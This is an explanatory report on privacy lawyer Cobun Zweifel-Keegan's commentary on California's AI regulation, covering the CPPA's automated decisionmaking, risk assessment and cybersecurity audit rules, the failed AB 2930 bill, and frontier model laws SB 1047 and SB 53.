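# Cobun Zweifel-Keegan on California's AI bills and automated decisionmaking rules

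## Who Zweifel-Keegan is and what California has tried to regulate

Cobun Zweifel-Keegan is a privacy lawyer and the Washington, D.C. managing director of the IAPP, an association of privacy and AI governance professionals. Since 2022 he has written its weekly column on US technology policy, "A view from DC". In that time California has made three efforts to regulate artificial intelligence. The state's privacy agency wrote rules on automated decisions, risk assessments and cybersecurity audits, which took effect in January 2026. AB 2930, a bill on automated decision tools, failed in 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the most capable AI models, in 2024 and signed a successor, SB 53, in 2025.

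Zweifel-Keegan came to the job from BBB National Programs, a nonprofit that runs self-regulation programs for American companies. According to the IAPP's profile, *Cobun Zweifel-Keegan*, he was deputy director of privacy initiatives there and advised on "voluntary—but enforceable" frameworks. The profile's two examples are Privacy Shield, which let American companies receive personal data from Europe until the EU's top court struck it down in 2020, and the Cross-Border Privacy Rules, which serve a similar purpose among Pacific economies. No law requires companies to join such a framework, but those that do promise publicly to follow its rules and accept an outside body that hears complaints. If a company breaks that promise, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can pursue it for deceiving people.

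His interest in AI at work also dates from his time at BBB National Programs. He helped develop programs there on the use of AI in employment, according to *Cobun Zweifel-Keegan*, his profile at Silicon Flatirons, a technology policy center at the University of Colorado where he is a fellow. The profile describes his writing as focused on the role of professionals and independent accountability mechanisms in spreading good privacy practice. His earlier research fellowship at the IAPP led to a book chapter on a related subject, which he wrote with the association's president, J. Trevor Hughes.

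The earliest instalments of the column, from March 2022, were roundups called "Heard around DC". Most now discuss one development for about a page and end by inviting readers to write in. Their subjects range widely. The column of 30 October 2026 covered a $220 million settlement between General Motors and state attorneys general over drivers' data (Zweifel-Keegan, in *The one-two punch is a knockout for driver privacy*), and the one five weeks later covered recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models. The readers are mostly people who have to make a company comply with new laws, and the column tends to focus on what a new rule will mean for them.

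### What counts as his view

The IAPP calls itself policy neutral. By November 2025, when Zweifel-Keegan's column looked back on a year of state privacy laws in *Is the US privacy patchwork here to stay?* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2025), it carried the label "opinion" and an editor's note stating that neutrality. According to the note, the association publishes opinion pieces so that its members hear a broad spectrum of views. The same note appears above *Researcher bridges privacy protection and data innovation* (Klein), a column by the association's Canadian country leader, so it is house policy rather than a disclaimer specific to Zweifel-Keegan.

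The IAPP does not back or oppose California's bills, so nothing Zweifel-Keegan writes commits the association. He expresses his own opinions but seldom supports a bill. In the November 2025 column, which is typical, he finds it "hard to say" whether a year of amendments and rulemaking has made the state patchwork (the differing laws that businesses face where no single federal law applies) more or less divergent. He thinks new regulations will probably change companies' operations more than any of the amended statutes, and he predicts that the patchwork will last. These judgments are about effects and don't show whether he approves of the rules.

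His signed columns are the best evidence of what he thinks, though he writes them weekly, about events that are still unfolding. Co-authored analyses are weaker evidence, because someone else may have written any given sentence. The IAPP's list of his contributions includes an article on the privacy agency's draft rules, "CPPA's draft automated decision-making rules unpacked", but the list shows no co-authors for any item, so it shows only that he contributed to the work. The same list includes the association's tracker of state AI bills, which records what each bill covers and how far it has progressed. The tracker is useful for checking his facts but doesn't show whether he likes a bill.

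Statements to reporters need more care, since the reporter chooses what to keep. When California completed its automated decision rules, StateScoop, a news outlet that covers state government, reported that Zweifel-Keegan said the rules offered much-needed clarity. In the emailed statement it then quoted, he was less emphatic, saying the rules "add clarity to some important questions", such as how the privacy law applies to employees. The phrase "much-needed" is the reporter's, though it may fairly summarize something else he told the outlet.

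News articles by IAPP staff are not statements of Zweifel-Keegan's views, even when they cover the same subjects. For example, Andrews reported in *Why targeted AI action could be the path for US regulation* that attorneys general from Massachusetts and Texas predicted narrow AI laws, on matters such as children's safety online, would do better than comprehensive ones. The article's publication on the IAPP's site is not evidence of whether Zweifel-Keegan agrees with them.

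### How California makes these rules

The California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 (CCPA), the state's general privacy law for businesses, is the oldest of the laws involved. It lets people find out what personal information a company holds about them, have the company delete it, and stop the company from selling it. Since 2023 it has also protected employees and job applicants, whom most other states' privacy laws leave out. This is one reason the CCPA can apply to hiring decisions.

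In November 2020 voters amended the CCPA by passing a ballot measure, Proposition 24. The measure created the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA), with a five-member board, to write and enforce rules under the act. It required the agency to write rules on several subjects, including cybersecurity audits, risk assessments and automated decisions. The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog quotes the measure as calling for rules on "access and opt-out rights" wherever a business uses automated decisionmaking technology. An access right lets a person ask how a business used the technology on them, and an opt-out right lets them refuse its use.

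In 2023, having a privacy agency regulate AI was close to the mainstream American approach. The leading federal privacy bill of 2022, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, would have required companies to assess the impact of their algorithms. In *Could the Senate act on AI before privacy?*, published in June 2023, Zweifel-Keegan expected the bill's next version to keep an active role for privacy rules on AI. Congress never passed the bill, but California already had a privacy agency with a regulatory mandate.

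The agency was slow to use it. Its first set of rules, which brought older regulations into line with the ballot measure, was due by July 2022. *Crossing the Finish Line*, by the law firm Perkins Coie, attributes the delay to staffing, noting that the agency lost two board members and did not formally open the process until a week after the deadline. The state approved the first set on 29 March 2023, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations (March 2023)*. Rules on automated decisions were left for a later set.

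An agency rule can become law without a vote in the legislature or the governor's signature. The agency publishes a draft, takes public comments, revises the draft, and puts it to a vote of its board. The rule then goes to the Office of Administrative Law, a state body that checks whether the agency had the authority to make the rule and wrote it clearly, but doesn't judge whether the policy is wise. The board voted unanimously for the automated decision rules on 24 July 2025, and the office then had 30 business days to approve or reject them, according to the National Law Review's *California Regulator Finalizes CCPA Rules for Automated Decision Making* (2025). The California Privacy Protection Agency announced the final rules on 23 September, almost five years after the ballot measure, in *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025).

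A bill must pass both the Assembly and the Senate. If the second house changes the text, the first must vote again to accept the changes, a step called concurrence. On 14 September 2023 the Senate concurred in the Assembly's amendments to the Delete Act, a privacy bill that set up a single system for asking data brokers to erase personal information. In the column *The professor and the politicos*, Zweifel-Keegan noted that the bill was now one step from becoming law. The remaining step was the governor's decision to sign the bill, veto it, or let it become law unsigned. The legislature can override a veto only by a two-thirds vote in each house, which it almost never attempts.

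Many bills never reach the governor. A committee can hold a bill back, or its author can decline to bring it to a final vote, and the bill then dies at the end of the two-year session without a recorded decision against it. AB 2930 stalled this way. A veto, by contrast, comes with a message giving the governor's reasons, which the drafters of the next bill can try to address. According to Lily Li, a California lawyer, Newsom advised caution about regulating a new technology when he vetoed SB 1047. A year later, he signed a slate of AI laws.

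### Regulating a use and regulating a model

The three California efforts differ in what they regulate as well as in how they fared. The CPPA's rules and AB 2930 regulate uses of AI. Suppose a bank uses a scoring system to turn down every loan applicant below a certain score. A law of this type might require the bank to warn applicants, explain a refusal or offer an alternative to the automated system. It would apply whether the score came from the newest AI or from a twenty-year-old formula.

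A law on models applies earlier, and to a different company. Under SB 53, a model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations is a frontier model, and its developer has duties before any bank has bought access to it. SB 1047 took the same approach. In *Everyone is talking about recursive self-improvement* (December 2026), Zweifel-Keegan described both bills as treating the model as an "artifact", a finished thing that can be packaged and reviewed at set points in its development. He listed the usual obligations as evaluations before release, safety frameworks and incident reports, and contrasted them with newer proposals to limit the pace of AI development.

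From the start, American lawmakers have tried to regulate both the creation of AI models and their use. State legislatures introduced nearly 200 AI bills in 2023 alone, and the state and federal bills together covered both, according to the National Law Review's *Federal Policymakers* (2023). A single law can also target both. Colorado's 2024 AI law is about consequential decisions such as hiring and lending, but it also put extensive duties on the developers of the systems. Whether a law targets development or use affects who should regulate. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, found the case for federal rules strongest in model development, because that is a national industry and the federal government is building expertise in it that states lack. By that argument, the case for federal rather than state regulation is stronger for SB 53 than for a rule about how a Californian bank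 treats Californian borrowers.

In 2023, before any of the California measures had been decided, Zweifel-Keegan mostly favored regulating the uses of AI. That October, in *Sectoral rules make US AI governance policy leader*, he praised "the depth and deliberate nature" of the American practice of leaving each industry or problem to a specialist agency. His example was the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the federal laws against discrimination at work and had concluded that its existing powers covered hiring software. He concluded more generally that a law about fair or safe outcomes applies "just as clearly to the use of AI systems" as to what people do unaided, so an employer that may not reject applicants for their race may not buy software that does so.

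He also gave industry standards a large role. The column sets the EEOC's guidance beside three sets of hiring principles from outside government. One set came from BBB National Programs, where he had worked on AI in employment. The column doesn't mention that work, which is a small omission, but he did favor industry standards. In June 2023 he had written that efforts like the BBB National Programs principles, which came with an independent certification scheme, could help settle whether the company that builds a hiring system or the company that uses it is responsible for it.

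One difficulty with relying on existing law appears in the October column, where Charlotte Burrows, then chair of the EEOC, worried that knowledge of what the software does is "very closely held". An applicant cannot complain of discrimination that nobody can see, and an antidiscrimination law does not by itself make an employer reveal that software sorted the applicants. The access right in Proposition 24 addresses that problem and covers lenders and landlords as well as employers. Zweifel-Keegan did not discuss that right in the column. The column also can't safely be read as a verdict on AB 2930, because he was writing about federal agencies some months before the bill existed.

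On 30 October 2023 President Biden issued Executive Order 14110, which covered both AI models and their uses. It required developers of very powerful models to test them and report to the government, while draft guidance published alongside it set out how federal agencies should manage AI that affects people's rights or safety. In his column that week, *All the president's ministers*, Zweifel-Keegan granted that the rules for the most advanced systems "may be the most exciting", but he expected the wider governance rules to have "an even greater impact on future norms and best practices". That forecast has held up only in part. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and by December 2026 Zweifel-Keegan was devoting a whole column to frontier models and their successors.

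His other theme that autumn was definitions. *The fight over defining AI is far from over*, from November 2023, argues that once lawmakers define AI broadly enough to include simple software, they have to separate high-risk systems from the rest and keep the heaviest duties, such as outside review, for the riskiest. Drawing that line is hard. He used the order's definition of AI to show how much the choice between "and" and "or" can matter. A system has to make only one of predictions, recommendations or decisions to qualify, but it must also perceive "real and virtual environments", and he asked whether a system that perceives only one kind would count. The order's test for powerful models had five parts, all required, and used words like "broad", "easily" and "serious" that lawyers could dispute for years. "A law that does not apply to anything has no power at all," he concluded. The CPPA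 was then working on a problem of this kind, because Proposition 24 had required it to regulate automated decisionmaking technology without defining the term.

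## The privacy agency's rules on automated decisions, risk assessments and audits

The CPPA released its first draft rules on automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT), including a proposed definition, on 27 November 2023. It expected to begin formal rulemaking the following year, according to its *A New Landmark for Consumer Control Over Their Personal Information* (2023). The IAPP published "CPPA's draft automated decision-making rules unpacked" shortly before the agency's board met on 8 December to discuss the draft. Zweifel-Keegan contributed to the article but may not have been its only author.

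### The 2023 draft

The CPPA's *Draft Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations* (2023) defined the technology very broadly, as any system, software or process that uses personal information and computation to "make or execute a decision or facilitate human decisionmaking". A credit score that a loan officer consults before making her own decision would count, because it would facilitate that decision.

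The IAPP article focused on the word "facilitate". It compared the draft with the broadest part of Colorado's privacy regulations, which cover automated processing even when a human is involved. Colorado allowed businesses some extra exceptions to the opt-out in those cases, while California's draft had the same exceptions regardless of how much a person contributed. The article also contrasted the draft with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which prohibits fully automated decisions unless the business has a legal basis for them. California proposed to cover many more systems than the GDPR, but with milder requirements. The article predicted that companies would struggle to offer opt-outs in so many settings.

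Even when a technology met the definition, people had rights only if the business used it in one of six ways. One was to make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing someone a loan, a home, insurance, a job or health care. Two others were profiling (automatically analyzing a person's traits or behavior) of workers, job applicants or students, and profiling of anyone in a public place such as a store or a park. The remaining three, which were only options for the board to discuss, were profiling for behavioral advertising, profiling children under 16, and using personal information to train ADMT. The article gave particular attention to the training option because it would have let people keep their information out of the training of some AI systems.

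A business using ADMT in any of these ways would have had to give notice beforehand, explaining the purpose and the right to opt out. Anyone who asked could have learned the system's logic, its intended output, how the business would use that output, and whether anyone had tested the system for validity, reliability and fairness. If the system led to a refusal of goods or services, the business would have had to say so without being asked. The business could not have used the system on anyone who opted out in advance, and would have had 15 business days to stop after a later request.

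The opt-out had exceptions for security, fraud prevention and safety, and for delivering a service the person had requested. A business relying on the last exception had to show that it had no reasonable alternative to the technology.

The article ended with a forecast that the rules, whatever their final form, would "likely have an outsized impact on data governance processes for years to come".

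### How the rules narrowed

When the board moved the drafts forward on 8 March 2024, members were far from agreeing on how far California should go compared with other states, Andrews reported for the IAPP. The definition of automated decisionmaking technology had already changed by then. The March text covered technology that would "substantially facilitate" human decisionmaking, according to Orrick's *CPPA releases latest draft of automated decision-making technology regulation* (2024). By October, the CPPA's *Draft Text of Regulations* (2024) had explained that this meant using the technology's output as a key factor in a person's decision. The rules would still cover the loan officer's use of a credit score if she relied on it heavily.

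On 8 November 2024 the board voted to advance the proposal, according to *What Is ADMT?*, SHRM's explainer for human resources managers. Formal rulemaking opened two weeks later with the CPPA's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024), which kept the October definition. Alastair Mactaggart, a board member who had helped draft Proposition 24, was among the doubters at the November meeting. CalChamber's *CCPA Rulemaking* (2025), the state chamber of commerce's comment on the proposal, quotes him saying that automated decisionmaking "is just a tool" and does not inherently affect privacy.

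CalChamber asked the agency to limit the opt-out to significant decisions made without human involvement. It also wanted the agency to delete the provisions on behavioral advertising and AI training, along with every reference to artificial intelligence. It argued in part that a decision cannot be called automated if a person can overturn it, and that software that only supports a decision does not make one.

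The revised text of 9 May 2025 gave CalChamber most of this. It made a large legal change by redefining ADMT as technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decisionmaking. Advertising and AI training no longer gave people a right to opt out of ADMT, and the text no longer mentioned AI. The CPPA said it removed those references to simplify implementation. When a commenter worried that companies might now call their algorithms AI to escape the rules, the agency replied that the definition covers any technology that replaces human decisionmaking to that degree, so deleting the references made little legal difference.

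In July the board voted unanimously to adopt the May text without further changes. The agency estimated that the narrower scope cut businesses' compliance costs over ten years from $9.725 billion to $4.835 billion, according to DWT's *California Privacy Regulator Finalizes Automated Decisionmaking, Cybersecurity, and Risk Assessment Regulations* (2025). The CPPA's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology, and Insurance Regulations* gives 22 September as the date of final approval. Zweifel-Keegan is not known to have commented on the May changes when they were made.

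### The final rules on automated decisions

The text in force is the CPPA's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026). Under it, a business substantially replaces human decisionmaking when it uses a technology's output to decide "without human involvement". For a person's role to count as involvement, that person must:

- know how to interpret and use the output;
- review and analyze the output and any other relevant information;
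- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

The rules apply only to a "significant decision", one that provides or denies financial or lending services, housing, education, work or pay, or health care. The 2023 draft also listed insurance, criminal justice and essential goods, but these are no longer included. Earlier drafts also covered decisions about "access to" a service. Francis and Gluck (2025) point out in *CCPA Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, and Cybersecurity Audits*, an issue brief for the Future of Privacy Forum, that this wording might have covered a navigation app that directs someone to a hospital.

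Businesses that use ADMT for significant decisions must comply from 1 January 2027. They must give notice when or before they collect the information, stating the specific purpose, the categories of information that affect the output, and what happens to people who opt out. A company that later decides to use ADMT on data it already holds must give notice first. On request, businesses must also explain how the system processed a person's information and what part the output played in the decision. Francis and Gluck expect difficulty where a company has bought software it cannot explain, because the company, not the vendor, must provide the explanation.

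The opt-out has three main exceptions. A business does not have to offer an opt-out if people can appeal to a human reviewer who understands the output and can overturn the decision. It also does not have to offer one for software used solely to judge whether applicants can do a job or a course, as long as the software works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. A similar exception covers software used solely to assign work or set pay.

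### One hiring decision under both versions

Suppose a retailer covered by the CCPA receives 2,000 applications for 40 warehouse jobs. Software scores each applicant and rejects everyone below a cutoff, and nobody looks at the rejections.

The 2023 draft clearly covered the retailer, both because it was deciding who gets a job and because it was profiling applicants. Applicants would have received notice and could have opted out. The retailer would have had trouble showing that it had no alternative, because the draft presumed one existed if the industry had ever used one, and employers have long read applications by hand. The draft's example of a business that might be able to show this was a job-matching service that had to screen thousands of résumés within hours to fill same-day work.

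The final rules also cover this retailer. Applicants must get notice and can ask for an explanation, but they may have no right to opt out, because the retailer can use the hiring exception if its software measures only the ability to do the job. A score that also predicted whether an applicant would soon leave for another employer would probably not qualify, since the regulations exclude interest in other jobs from "performance at work". The exception was harder to use in an earlier version. An agency fact sheet from the drafting stage lists an evaluation of the technology as the condition for it (CPPA), while the final text requires the right result but not the evaluation.

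Now suppose a recruiter reviews every score. She knows what it measures, reads the application alongside it, and can advance anyone the software would reject. The 2023 draft still covers the software because it facilitates her decision. Under the final rules, the software is no longer ADMT, so the retailer owes applicants no ADMT notice, explanation or opt-out. But if she approves hundreds of rejections an hour without opening the applications, the final rules apply because she isn't analyzing anything.

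The second retailer must still follow anti-discrimination law. Separate state civil rights rules on automated systems in employment took effect on 1 October 2025, according to the law firm Akin (2025), and they apply even when a person makes the final decision. They may not help a rejected applicant who never learns that software scored her, the problem Burrows raised at the EEOC in 2023.

### Risk assessments and cybersecurity audits

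The rules on risk assessments still cover most of the uses dropped from the ADMT rules. A business must write an assessment before it sells or shares personal information, processes sensitive information, or uses ADMT for a significant decision. It must also write one before inferring people's traits from systematic observation of them as workers, students or applicants, or from their presence in a sensitive location. Finally, it must write one before using personal information to train ADMT for significant decisions, or to train technology that recognizes faces or emotions. Francis and Gluck found no requirement to assess AI training in other states' general privacy laws.

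The 2023 article noted that the two sets of draft rules belonged together, and the connection turned out to matter more than the article suggested. A company that profiles workers or trains AI must still assess and document the risks, but those activities alone no longer require it to give the people concerned notice or a way to refuse.

In a risk assessment, a business weighs the benefits of a use against its risks to privacy, after allowing for safeguards. The requirement took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses have until 31 December 2027 to assess uses that were already under way. By 1 April 2028 they must send the agency a summary and an attestation that they completed the assessments. They have to hand over the full report only if the agency or the state attorney general demands it. Companies must review each assessment at least every three years, according to StateScoop.

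The rules also require yearly cybersecurity audits from businesses whose handling of personal information poses a significant security risk. The auditor must be qualified and independent, and a senior executive has to attest that the audit took place. An audit done for another purpose can count if it meets the requirements. The California Privacy Protection Agency set the deadlines for the first certifications by revenue:

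| Annual revenue | First certification due |
|---|---|
| Over $100 million | 1 April 2028 |
| $50 million to $100 million | 1 April 2029 |
| Under $50 million | 1 April 2030 |

### Clarity and the objections to the rules

In his September 2025 statement to StateScoop, Zweifel-Keegan cited the treatment of employees as his example of how the rules add clarity. He has a good case, because the regulations list hiring, promotion, pay, work assignment and dismissal as significant decisions, and they exempt some routine uses of employees' sensitive information, such as running payroll, from risk assessments. Employers can therefore tell which of their activities to examine. The rules are less clear about how much review a recruiter must do, and Francis and Gluck note that the rules don't spell out what a human reviewer's authority must include.

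He also advised privacy teams to give top priority to audits and automated decision systems and to verify compliance before 1 January 2026. This was good advice about preparation, but the date was confusing because the duties on automated decisions were still more than a year away and the first audit certifications more than two. The risk assessments, which he did not single out, did begin that January.

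In November 2025 Zweifel-Keegan ranked new regulations, including California's rules and pending ones in states such as New Jersey, above the amendments nine states made to their statutes that year in practical effect. The CPPA's estimate that compliance will cost nearly $5 billion over ten years supports his view. Most of the compliance work may have little to do with automated decisions, though. Agency staff expected the narrowed ADMT rules to apply to only about 10% of the firms that the CCPA covers, according to EPIC's *Coalition Comment to the CPPA on Rulemaking* (2025), a letter from labor and consumer groups.

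Industry critics think the cost is still too high. Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law and Economics, a research group, told StateScoop that the framework "remains rigid" and that audits and risk assessments would be a substantial expense for businesses of all sizes. He also thought the rules made the patchwork worse. The May changes address his objection less than CalChamber's, because he was mainly criticizing the parts that the agency had kept. A separate argument, which also recurred in the debate over AB 2930, was whether an agency should write such rules rather than the legislature.

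The labor and consumer groups objected that the agency had conceded too much. They wrote that the text included none of the recommendations in their January 2025 letter, and they blamed an "intense campaign" to influence the agency. The sequence of drafts fits their account, as does Bloomberg Government's *California Privacy Agency Adopts Automated Tech, Cyber Rules* (2025), which describes a pared-down package after strong industry pushback. This doesn't prove that lobbying caused the changes, because the agency may also have found the legal arguments persuasive or wanted to cut costs.

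The coalition exaggerates when it claims that "even a modicum of human involvement" takes a system out of the rules, because that involvement has to pass a three-part test. Its better argument is that employers apply the test themselves. An employer that decides its recruiters do enough tells nobody about the software, so neither the workers nor the agency would know that there was a decision to challenge. The groups also regretted the loss of the notice after an adverse decision. In their example, a fast food worker fired by an algorithm would have to guess that one was involved before asking about it.

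### On the eve of compliance

Zweifel-Keegan (2026) returned to the subject on 20 November in *A view from DC*, welcoming the "long-awaited" rules as giving substance to what had been a placeholder in the privacy law. He called qualifying as ADMT "a relatively high bar in California". Francis and Gluck use almost the same phrase about human involvement, which seems to imply the opposite, since a demanding standard for human review brings more systems under the rules. Both descriptions are fair, because a company can easily avoid the rules if it is willing to pay people to review each decision properly, but has no good way to avoid them otherwise.

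His comparison with Colorado shows how much of the 2023 analysis is out of date. The article had described California's rules as equal in breadth to Colorado's broadest. By 2026 Colorado had replaced its AI law with a narrower one, also due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but even that was broader than California's rules. It covers technology used to "make, guide or assist" a consequential decision, so long as the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, so it would probably cover the careful recruiter's software. Colorado also requires an explanation after an adverse decision, which is roughly what the California coalition had wanted to keep. But he noted that California goes further in requiring an opt-out or a human appeal, subject to the exceptions.

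His summary slightly overstates the access right by including "the specific output itself", such as an applicant's score. Francis and Gluck say the explanation "may include" this, and the coalition complained that employers no longer had to share it. An applicant may therefore learn how the scoring works without learning her score.

The forecast of an outsized effect on data governance has not yet been tested for automated decisions. Companies that operate in both states will have to follow the stricter rule on each point or run separate programs, as Privacy World's *California Privacy Agency Rolls Out New Regulations and Approves $1.35 Million Penalty* (2025) warned when comparing California's rules with other states'. The agency has meanwhile turned to other work. In July 2026 it began its first industry audit, of how gig economy platforms handle consumers' and workers' information, according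 to Law360's *Calif. Privacy Agency Targets Gig Economy In Inaugural Audit*. On 4 December CalPrivacy (2026) proposed new rules on opt-out preference signals, which let people automatically refuse the sale of their information, for example through a browser setting.

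## AB 2930 and the failure of a general law on automated decision tools

While the CPPA was still redrafting its rules, the legislature considered a statute that would have covered much of the same ground. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, introduced AB 2930 in February 2024. Her similar bill from the year before, AB 331, had died in the Assembly Appropriations Committee. It would have let individuals sue companies, a provision she left out of AB 2930. According to the privacy committee's analysis of the new bill, *Automated decision tools* (2024), the bill's provisions came from the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles that the Biden White House published in 2022.

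### What the bill would have required

The bill changed often. The version that the Senate Judiciary Committee heard on 2 July 2024 defined an automated decision tool as an AI system that makes a consequential decision or is a "substantial factor" in one, meaning that it could alter the outcome. The original wording was "controlling factor". A coalition that included the union SEIU California had objected that companies would escape the law by having a person rubber-stamp the software's recommendations, and Bauer-Kahan lowered the threshold in April.

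The list of consequential decisions covered jobs, education, housing, utilities, health care, financial and legal services, adoption, voting, government benefits, bail, sentencing, and parole.

AB 2930 placed most of its duties on developers, who build the tools, and deployers, who use them. Each had to write an impact assessment before releasing or first using a tool, and again every year. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Automated decision tools* (2024) lists the required contents, including the tool's purpose, the information it collects, how a person would use or monitor it, and how the company had checked that it works. The most important part was an analysis of the risk of algorithmic discrimination. If that analysis found a "reasonable risk", the developer could not offer the tool and the deployer could not use it until they mitigated the risk.

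This went further than ordinary civil rights law, which mostly applies after someone has suffered discrimination. But the companies would have assessed themselves, although the coalition had asked for independent auditors. A deployer could also have skipped its own assessment if it used an unmodified tool as the developer intended and the developer had done the required assessment and paperwork.

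AB 2930 would have required that people receive notice before a tool was used to help make a decision about them. Afterwards, they could have gotten an explanation of the main factors and corrected any wrong data. They could have opted out only if the decision rested solely on the tool's output and an alternative was technically feasible.

Under AB 2930, a retailer that used software to score applicants for warehouse jobs would have had to give them notice and an explanation, even if a careful recruiter reviewed every score. Applicants could have asked for another process only if the software rejected people on its own. The CPPA's final rules, by contrast, don't require even notice when a recruiter reviews the scores this way.

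The bill gave the CPPA power to fine companies up to $10,000 per violation of the assessment rules. Each day a company used a tool without having submitted an assessment counted as a separate violation. The attorney general, local prosecutors and the state Civil Rights Department could sue, and a court could award $25,000 per violation involving discrimination. They had to give 45 days' notice before suing, and a company that fixed the problem in that time could avoid an injunction. Deployers with fewer than 55 employees did not have to write assessments unless their tools affected more than 999 people a year.

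### Supporters and opponents

The Assembly passed the bill 50 to 14. Microsoft and Workday, which sells personnel software, supported the original version, but neither was a registered supporter by July. By then, after amendments, Consumer Reports and several civil rights groups had come to support the bill.

Banks, insurers and hospitals opposed AB 2930, mainly arguing that other laws already regulated their industries. Google argued that discrimination is illegal with or without AI, and that the legislature should clarify the existing civil rights statutes if anyone doubted it. Google also disliked the phrase "unjustified differential treatment", which Bauer-Kahan replaced with "unlawful discrimination". In its 2025 civil rights rules on employment, California did some of what Google had suggested. According to the California Civil Rights Department's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval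 for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025), those rules also require employers to keep data from automated systems for at least four years. Those records could help someone prove discrimination, but keeping them is a much lighter duty than testing a tool before using it.

The bill's opponents included businesses and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that called it a "one-size-fits all solution" to a problem that depends heavily on context. A parole board and a warehouse use software for very different purposes, but the bill held them to nearly the same procedure.

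### Should the legislature or the agency act?

Both legislative committees noticed that the CPPA was working on the same problem. The agency's own staff set out the overlap in a memo to the board, Mahoney (2024), in *Legislative Update and Possible Authorization for CPPA's Positions on Pending Legislation*. The main differences at that point were:

| | AB 2930, July 2024 | CPPA draft, March 2024 |
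|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Businesses, nonprofits and government agencies | Businesses that meet the CCPA's size or data-sales tests |
| What triggers the duties | Consequential decisions | Significant decisions, extensive profiling and some AI training |
| When people can opt out | Fully automated decisions, if technically feasible | All covered uses of ADMT, with exemptions |
| Who enforces the main duties | Attorney general, local prosecutors and Civil Rights Department | CPPA |

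Mahoney warned that a company subject to both would struggle to comply, and that later amendments to the bill could increase the differences between the two. The memo recommended that the board support AB 2930 only if the legislature gave the agency power to enforce it and the option to write rules under it. Staff also wanted tighter exemptions and a provision allowing an assessment done for one law to count under the other. Bauer-Kahan had already improved the notice provisions and said she needed more time to consider the rest.

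The staff also asked her to extend the opt-out to decisions in which a tool played "a substantial role", because the bill covered only fully automated ones. That request looks odd in hindsight, since ten months later the agency narrowed its own rules to nearly the limit its staff had criticized.

The business coalition against the bill wanted less agency involvement. It asked for language to stop departments from "getting ahead of the Legislature and Governor" and thought the subject too important to leave to "unelected officials". In autumn 2024, Joe Duball reported for the IAPP that members of the CPPA's board were themselves weighing whether to leave the rules to lawmakers.

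But voters had given the agency this job in Proposition 24, so it was not simply acting prematurely. The coalition's objection still has some weight, because voters had left the agency to define the technology, which was a large policy choice. The agency had no power over city governments or courts, so only the legislature could have covered them. According to SHRM, Bauer-Kahan maintained in February 2025 that California needed a statute even though the agency was finishing its rules.

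### The end of the bill

On 15 August 2024 the Senate narrowed the bill to employment. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2930* (2024) shows every other category removed, leaving pay, promotion, hiring, firing and the automated assignment of tasks. After the amendment, banks and hospitals would have been covered only as employers.

This may have pleased business more than labor. In April, the coalition with SEIU California had asked Bauer-Kahan to remove the management of existing workers from the bill, because AI can harm workers in ways unrelated to discrimination. The California Nurses Association had made a similar request. By August, the bill largely covered the part they had wanted to handle separately.

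A further version on 28 August removed the CPPA and left enforcement to the Civil Rights Department, according to CalMatters' *AB 2930* (2024). The CPPA's staff had asked for more power in July. On 31 August, the last day of the session, Senator Thomas Umberg had the bill moved to the inactive file. It died without a final vote in the Senate, so it is hard to say which objection was decisive.

### Zweifel-Keegan on general and targeted laws

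Zweifel-Keegan is not known to have commented on AB 2930, but he has written several times about whether states will pass general AI laws or laws aimed at particular harms.

When Colorado's legislators proposed in spring 2025 to cut back their 2024 AI law, Zweifel-Keegan saw the proposal as part of a larger trend. He wrote that the debate had moved "from prioritizing risk management to privileging innovation". He connected the proposal with the CPPA's plan, announced the same week, to "drastically scale back" its own rules, and noted that the two sets of revisions were often similar. He did not say whether he welcomed the change.

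In a column that autumn, Zweifel-Keegan wrote that the political will for expansive AI laws had reached "a palpable low point", even in the states. He had just moderated a panel with James Maroney of Connecticut and Michelle Lopes Maldonado of Virginia, two legislators whose general AI bills had run into opposition from their governors. Maroney now planned to pursue "just a right to know", and Maldonado planned several targeted bills. An IAPP news report on SB 53, a targeted law on frontier models, cited a column, probably this one, on the move to narrower approaches.

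He called the change a "retreat to notice and choice", the older privacy model in which a company tells people what it is doing and lets them decide whether to accept it. He divided transparency into four layers: telling people that they are dealing with AI, telling them that a decision could affect their rights, letting them find out what data went into a system, and explaining what influenced the result. He accepted that this might look like minimal protection. He thought that whether it gave people any real choice or redress would depend on how lawmakers and companies put it into practice.

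The evidence from that year mostly supports him. The Future of Privacy Forum's review, *The State of State AI 2025*, also found that lawmakers were moving from broad frameworks to narrower measures based on disclosure. Only about 9% of the bills the Forum tracked became law, and most of those concerned government use of AI or state investment rather than duties on companies.

Zweifel-Keegan's 2026 column on chatbots, however, shows how demanding a targeted law can be. He described a legislative reaction "the likes of which we have rarely seen in tech policy", driven by fears for users' mental health and safety. Washington State had just passed a law on companion chatbots that lets individuals sue, and Oregon was about to add fixed damages. He thought the definitions were broad enough that a company using a chatbot to build brand loyalty might "easily stray into the regulated 'companion' territory".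 He expected nearly every company to use chatbots soon, so a law about one product could apply to much of the economy. The chatbot laws were also becoming another patchwork of state rules.

### AB 1018 and SB 947

Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan tried again in 2025 with AB 1018, which would have required evaluations of automated decision systems, notice to the people affected, and rights to correct data and appeal. The bill cleared the Assembly and two Senate committees but had more than 70 opponents, LAist reported. In September she paused it for a year to allow talks with the governor's office, according to her office's *1018 Legislative Update* (2025).

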